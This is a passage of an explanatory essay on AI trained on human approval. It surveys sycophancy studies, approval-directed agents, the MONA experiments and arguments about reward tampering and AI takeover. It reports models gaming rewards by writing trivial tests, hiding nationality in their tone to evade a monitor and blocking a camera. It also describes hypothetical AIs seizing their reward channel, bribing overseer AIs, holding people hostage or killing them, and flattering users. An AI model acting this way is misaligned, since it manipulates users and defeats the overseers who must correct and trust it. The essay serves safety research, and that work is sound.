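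In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, within days of release because it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, but it could not say how much of the effect came from the ratings. Before the launch, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

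Real conversations show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements or lead the user to act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' stories of persecution, or wrote all of a user's romantic messages and specified how many hours to wait before replying. Some people who sent such messages later regretted it, and one said "it wasn't me".

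In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. A model that Anthropic had trained to predict preferences for helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the riskier reply higher. Training on either signal could therefore reward the behavior that worried the researchers. Sharma and colleagues also offer a more innocent explanation, that people may want to hand over some of their decisions. They measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm, because they could seldom see what users did next, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users.

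None of this shows an AI changing what people want over time, though a randomised trial comes closer. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. About 2,000 British adults then talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session their appeal had faded and the gap was 4 points, yet people who had talked to them felt sadder when conversations ended and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their mental or social health. Because the researchers set the warmth themselves, the trial shows that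 such behaviour can change people, but not that a model would behave this way on its own.

Sycophancy varies a great deal between models and with how users phrase their prompts. *SWAY* (April 2026), a measurement method, scored six models on everyday moral disputes, with higher numbers meaning more sycophancy. When users stated their view plainly, a Mistral model scored 0.54 to 0.70 and three Claude models scored 0.13 to 0.22. But Claude Sonnet's score ranged from about zero, when a user asked a question, to 0.40, when a user gave a firm instruction. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (November 2026) compared four newer chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the same 1,000 prompts, and found that sycophancy also depends on whether one uses the chat website or the programming interface. A low score on one test is therefore weak evidence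 about how a model treats its users. Developers now train against the problem; OpenAI, for example, gave GPT-5 a reward signal to reduce sycophancy (*This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, 2026).

These studies show that flattery and deception can earn approval and that training can produce them, but not that a model plans to control people. A chatbot can learn to encourage gullible users because encouragement earned a thumbs-up, without understanding its effect on them. When Williams and colleagues gave their models a private space to reason, the models sometimes expressed a willingness to manipulate users, usually for the users' supposed good, but written reasoning may not reflect what drives a model's answers. Nearly all the training in that study used conversations of one or two steps. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly,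 so the long-term strategy in the arithmetic above remains untested.

An AI that set out to win approval by changing what people want would have to care about approval over a long period, foresee how people would change, and be able to change them. Greater capability would give it the foresight and the ability. If training makes a model care about its evaluations at all, Christiano puts the odds at about even that it will care about them over the long term. If it does, it is hard to see what in the AI's own goal would hold it back.

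### Judging the action in advance

In 2014, Christiano proposed using approval as a safeguard. His "approval-directed agent" estimates how highly its human overseer would rate each possible action after thinking it over at length. It then takes the action with the highest estimate, rather than trying to maximise the ratings it will receive.

If drugging its overseer would make the overseer rate everything a ten, an AI that maximises future ratings would count those ratings in the plan's favour. An approval-directed agent would instead predict what the overseer would think of the plan while sober, and reject it. It could still offer the music course, because someone who gives string quartets 1 point today can approve of learning to like them. Approval-direction would protect Bob less if he already believed in conspiracy theories, since he might think at length and still ask for more of them.

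The researcher Abram Demski compared Christiano's proposal to a known remedy for reward tampering. If an AI judges every plan by its present goals, it has no reason to rewrite those goals, because the plan to rewrite them scores badly. Christiano's agent instead judges plans by its overseer's present judgement. Byrnes (2026), in *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics*, thinks people sometimes work this way. Someone who is proud of being honest, and who admires a friend for valuing honesty, usually won't trick that friend into thinking them honest. The trick would win the friend's approval later, but imagining what the friend would say about it puts them off now. If Byrnes is right, a capable mind can have this kind of motive. But Byrnes rejects Christiano's methods for building such an AI and does not claim to have a better one.

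One difficulty is that no person can inspect every plan an AI considers. The AI would need a learned model of its overseer, and it would then choose plans that exploit any mistakes in that model. The overseer also may not understand the action. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing new technology and considering an approach whose name means nothing to the person judging it. Christiano accepted a version of this limit. In chess, the agent would play the moves its overseer thought were good, even if it could find better ones. An AI can also persuade the overseer to approve a bad action by describing it attractively. Finally, training might not produce an approval-directed agent. For the reasons Cotra gives, a system that behaved like one in training could have some other goal.

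Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a training method based on a similar idea. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that come after it. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", credits it only with

immediate reward + the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be,

and the overseer makes the forecast without seeing what the action leads to. In the ten-step example, ordinary training credits the nudge with the 90 points that follow it. MONA credits it with zero points for that step, plus whatever the overseer thinks of nudging.

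The team at Google DeepMind compared the two methods on three tasks:

- **Coding.** A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that almost anything passed. It earned more reward than the MONA model, but its programs did worse on a separate set of thorough tests.
- **Loans.** A model had to rewrite each loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide using only the rewritten version. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone, for instance by describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical ones. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed this. The MONA model's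 decisions did not depend on nationality.
- **Camera.** In a simple grid world, an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game once it saw a box go in. The ordinary agent blocked the camera with one box so that it could score twice. The MONA agent pushed in a single box and stopped.

The safeguard failed when approval depended on results. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's forecast with the actual outcome of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the job, and the hidden signals came back.

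MONA therefore removes a reason to influence people now for the sake of better ratings later. These experiments used tests, monitors and cameras rather than human raters, so extending the result to people is an inference. A drawback is that an AI trained this way will not learn brilliant strategies whose value its overseer cannot see. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because those systems could still do only limited harm.

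MONA does not prevent manipulation that wins approval immediately. Farquhar and colleagues show that a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval for its current action, for example by making a human rater expect good results from it. They say MONA cannot cure sycophancy, because a flattering reply is a single step. They advise keeping each step too small for the AI to do anything unacceptably dangerous within it, and they warn that this could severely constrain systems far more capable than people. If an AI could permanently change someone's mind in one conversation, a single conversation would be too long a step.

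## Would such an AI need people alive, or spare them?

If the AI's goal requires a manager to enter high ratings, the AI has a reason to keep the manager alive, though possibly drugged. If the goal doesn't require a manager, people will survive only if the AI has some other reason to keep them alive.

### The box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced AI would try to take control of whatever delivers its reward. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument by imagining a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1. The number is a perfect measure of how good the world is. A camera films the display, software reads the number, and the AI receives it as reward. Because the measure is perfect, any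 problem must arise between the box and the AI.

The AI has to work out what produces its reward, which could be the number on the box or the number the camera sees. Past observations can't separate these hypotheses, because the camera has always filmed the box. But the AI can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the lens. The reward will match the paper, because people wired the system that way, and the AI will conclude that it should control what the camera sees. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the camera checks for a smiling human instead, and the AI glues a photograph of a smiling human over the camera, so real people matter to it only because they might take the photograph down.

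Developers could try adding a button that marks such rewards as invalid. Cohen replies that the camera hypothesis would need only a small amendment: reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button.

A rough calculation shows when the test is worth running. Let *p* be the probability that the AI gives to the camera hypothesis, *g* the extra reward per step that it would expect from controlling the camera, *H* the number of steps it cares about, and *k* the reward it gives up to run the test. Testing pays when

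*p* × *g* × *H* > *k*.

If *p* is 1%, *g* is 0.1 and *k* is 1, the AI would run the test only if it cares about more than 1,000 steps. An AI with a horizon of a million steps would therefore run it, unlike one that cares only about the next five.

The argument depends on six assumptions. In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen discusses how each might fail.

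1. The AI forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person would. Turner's objection applies here, since a system might earn reward without ever thinking about where it comes from. Cohen accepts this for chess, where wanting to win is enough. But an AI that faces one new video game after another has to find out what scores points before it can score them, and Cohen thinks some valuable real-world work is like that.
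2. The AI plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test when the answer is worth more than the test costs. Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent that would not, but expects ordinary progress to produce agents that would.
3. The AI has no strong built-in bias towards the box hypothesis. A chess program probably would have one, because "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that stores the results of games. An AI that works in the real economy has to understand computers and cameras anyway.
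4. The test is cheap. Cohen thinks a brilliant agent could usually find a cheap one, unless it cares only about the near future.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an AI with a wide enough range of actions can probably do it. Lasting control of the reward might be impossible for an AI that developers seal in with its human operator until each task ends, which is another of Cohen's designs.
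6. A sufficiently advanced AI can beat a weaker opponent at a game that it is possible to win.

The game in the sixth assumption is a contest for energy. An AI that simply wrote the maximum reward into its own memory would expect people to notice and switch it off, so it has to secure the reward against them. It can never make the reward perfectly safe. Cohen told Hear This Idea that the AI will build more defences if they would raise its chance of a million years of full reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, and that it will also defend against comets. People want some of the same energy to grow food. On this argument, they die because they lose that contest, even if the AI isn't hostile to them.

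Cohen also estimates the chance that laws, surveillance, caution or a failed assumption will save people. Even deliberately optimistic guesses add up to at most 61%, which leaves at least a 39% chance of catastrophe. Only 10 of those 61 points come from the possibility that careless developers' systems all happen to break one of the assumptions.

The argument is harder to apply to an AI trained on a person's approval. Cohen notes that an AI convinced that its reward comes from someone's satisfaction might hesitate to take over the world, because that person might not be satisfied with the result. The AI could test this belief by entering a rating of nine itself, and getting the same reward as for a nine from the manager would count against it. That result would redirect an AI that wants reward, but an AI that had come to want the manager's good opinion for its own sake could learn where reward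 comes from and carry on as before. Cohen and colleagues' conclusion therefore applies to AIs that treat reward as evidence of what they should pursue, and for those AIs people are an obstacle.

### Whose approval, and how many people

Cotra asks what Alex, the AI in her scenario, would do once it was powerful enough to overrule its human trainers. The trainers can't give Alex a perfect score every time, because to train it they have to score better work higher than worse work. Alex could therefore always get more reward by taking control of the scoring. How it would treat people depends on what it takes "reward" to mean.

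If Alex cares about the number that a data centre stores, it can seize the building, change the number and defend it. It would then not need people, and would have some reason to get rid of anyone who might change the number back. If it cares about certain people entering a high number, it can take them hostage and force them to enter it. If it cares about people believing that it is doing well, it can control everything they see and show them invented logs and impressive reports of work that never happened. It could also change their beliefs directly, with drugs, brain surgery or indoctrination.

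Only goals about people's ratings or beliefs give an AI a reason to keep people alive, and neither requires many of them. An AI that held people hostage for their ratings would need only those whose ratings count, perhaps a few thousand contractors out of eight billion people. Sceptics would be an obstacle to an AI that wants to be believed, and Cotra's list of options includes killing less gullible people. The list also includes copying people onto computers and editing the copies, which would satisfy the goal without any living bodies.

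In the "race" ending of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of AI development with two endings, an AI replaces humans as its source of approval. Companies and governments keep trusting AI systems that pursue their own goals. By 2030, the AI's factories and solar panels have filled the land set aside for them, and people are in the way of further expansion. The AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and stores scans of their brains. Later, bioengineered creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves" sit in office-like settings, read reports on the AI's progress and approve of everything. This satisfies some of the drives of Agent-4, the earlier AI whose values prevailed, though most of those drives concern research and working code.

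The scenario is a best guess, not evidence, but its creatures illustrate a possibility that the forecast of captive, approving humans leaves out, which is that the AI could replace humans altogether. In training, everyone whose approval counted was an ordinary living human, so the ratings can't show whether the AI wants the approval of those people, of humans in general, or of anything that can express approval. If the AI will accept substitutes, a species bred to approve is a more efficient and dependable source of approval than sedated humans, just as Bostrom's looped digital minds are a more efficient source of pleasure than electrodes. People are safe from replacement only if the AI's goal happens to refer to them in particular.

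### An AI that cares only about today's task

An AI that wants only a rating of nine for today's inspection report gains nothing from controlling next year's ratings. If it planned only five steps ahead, it wouldn't use the sheet of paper or start a war. Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted system should not behave as the paper describes.

Such an AI might also be easy to satisfy. Its goal is a high number in a file that its developers own, so they could promise it that number in return for reporting the leak honestly, and could keep the promise with almost no effort. This deal would not satisfy an AI that always seeks one more layer of defence around its reward.

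The bargain has weaknesses. If developers gave full marks for everything during training, they would lose the signal they train on, and the AI would have to believe that they would keep their promise. Other AIs could also make it an offer. Cohen imagines an advanced AI telling the weaker systems that oversee it that it will secure maximum reward for all of them if they raise no alarm. A short-sighted overseer would accept much less, such as maximum reward for a few hours.

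Even if the bargain holds, people survive because there has been no takeover, not because an AI keeps them alive for their approval. The bargain also protects people only from short-sighted AIs, and Cohen expects many people and companies to want an AI that plans for the long term.

### A trillionth part

An AI with no use for people might still keep them alive if it cared about them very slightly. Christiano has debated this at length with the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. Christiano measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend helping weaker agents get what they want. Soares concedes that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on this, in precisely the right way, the people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future.

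Christiano thinks small amounts of kindness are probably common. Humans are the only intelligent species we have observed, and he estimates that they would spend well over a millionth of their resources on the wishes of existing weak creatures. Training puts almost no pressure on an AI to lose so small a preference, because it hardly affects behaviour. An AI with many jumbled preferences is also more likely to have a kind one. Christiano therefore finds it strange to be confident that an AI would care a million times less than people do.

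Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone, expects that it would not even leave Earth its sunlight. Earth is a disc of radius *r* facing the Sun from a distance *d*, so the share of the Sun's output that it intercepts is

π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (6,371 km)² / (4 × (149.6 million km)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 ten-billionths. An AI that had only the Sun would have to give up about 450 times a trillionth of its energy to leave Earth in daylight. With 450 such stars, a trillionth would just cover it. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars like the Sun, a trillionth of the output is a tenth of one star's, more than 200 million times what Earth receives.

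Yudkowsky argues that an AI would not have a reason to keep people alive just because doing so would take few resources. Rich people don't give money to strangers just because they would hardly miss it, and an AI that can use all the energy it can get can also use Earth's share. Christiano's argument relies on the AI caring about people a little, as well as on how few resources they need, so the dispute is mostly about whether the AI would care at all.

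Even if it does, slight caring need not buy a slight share of the resources. Let *w* be the value that the AI puts on people's survival and *c* the cost of sparing them, both as fractions of everything it could otherwise achieve. If its other goals have no point at which more resources matter less, it spares people only when

*w* > *c*.

If sparing people means giving up only Earth's sunlight and the AI expects to have a galaxy, *c* is about 4.5 × 10⁻²¹, and a *w* of a trillionth is more than enough. But keeping eight billion people alive while it builds might delay the AI's expansion into space, and some distant galaxies would move out of reach in the meantime. If the AI loses one galaxy in a billion to the delay, *c* is 10⁻⁹ and the same *w* is a thousand times too small.

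Keeping people alive could also be a security risk for the AI. *But why would the AI kill us?* gives stopping people from building other AIs as one reason to kill them early. In *AI 2027*, too, the killing happens early, while the AI is short of room on Earth.

An AI could therefore care slightly about people and still cause enormous loss of life. Christiano himself thinks an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, and names rapid industrialisation and conflict as causes. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt similarly expects that large fractions of people would die but that literal extinction is unlikely. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, and adds that whether the expected toll is 25% or 90% probably shouldn't change what people do now.

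### Kindness that people would not want

Soares mainly objects that an AI could "satisfy" a weak agent in many ways, most of them bad for the agent. It might grant people's wishes, so that only the most careful wishers end up alive and well. It might follow what people say they want, or what their behaviour suggests they want. If it tries to satisfy a baby's preferences, it has to decide whether the baby should grow up. Soares also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He thinks that if people met a young alien species, they would sooner teach it the meaning of friendship than give it what it wanted.

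Christiano replies that a person acting out of ordinary kindness tries something else, or leaves the other party alone, when they see that their help is hated. Respecting people's wishes usually includes respecting their independence, and an AI can recognize that people object to being murdered without first settling philosophical questions.

This is a good answer to harms people can recognise and refuse. Soares is more worried about people who agree to each step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Asking them along the way runs into the problem Carroll and colleagues describe, because the earlier steps have already changed the person answering.

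Early in the exchange, Soares guessed that people would die. He later shifted somewhat towards thinking that an AI might keep existing people and warp them in a direction it preferred. He put the chance of this at at least 1 in 1000, and was unsure where his view would settle. An AI with no interest in people's ratings could therefore still keep them alive but altered, because it cares about them in its own peculiar way.

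### What training on approval adds

An AI trained on approval is somewhat more likely to care about people than one with a random goal. Christiano points out that developers select AIs for doing things people like and for seeming kind, and that AIs also learn by imitating humans, who are kind to some degree. Cotra allows that a drive to help humans is likelier than an arbitrary one, because it would have raised Alex's reward early in training, before Alex understood its situation. But she doubts that this drive would outweigh the others that helped early on, and she has the same doubt about a habit of honesty.

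Training also continues after the AI has become clever, whereas evolution shaped human kindness when humans were much less intelligent than such an AI. Christiano accepts that an AI trained for long enough on tasks where kindness is a serious liability would eventually lose it. Kindness that uses only a trillionth of the AI's resources should rarely be a serious liability. But a preference that small would also have little effect on ratings, so training on them can hardly select for it, and whether it appears depends on quirks of how networks learn.

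Approval has more influence on what the AI would care about. Raters reward an AI for pleasing them, which often means helping them, but not in cases like the hidden leak. If an AI came out of this training fond of people, it might be fondest of them when they were pleased. Its ideal person could then be far easier to please than any real one, much as a corgi is easier to live with than a wolf. Training on approval therefore probably makes a powerful AI more likely to keep something like people around, but it does much less to ensure that they would be the people alive today or that they would be living as they wished.
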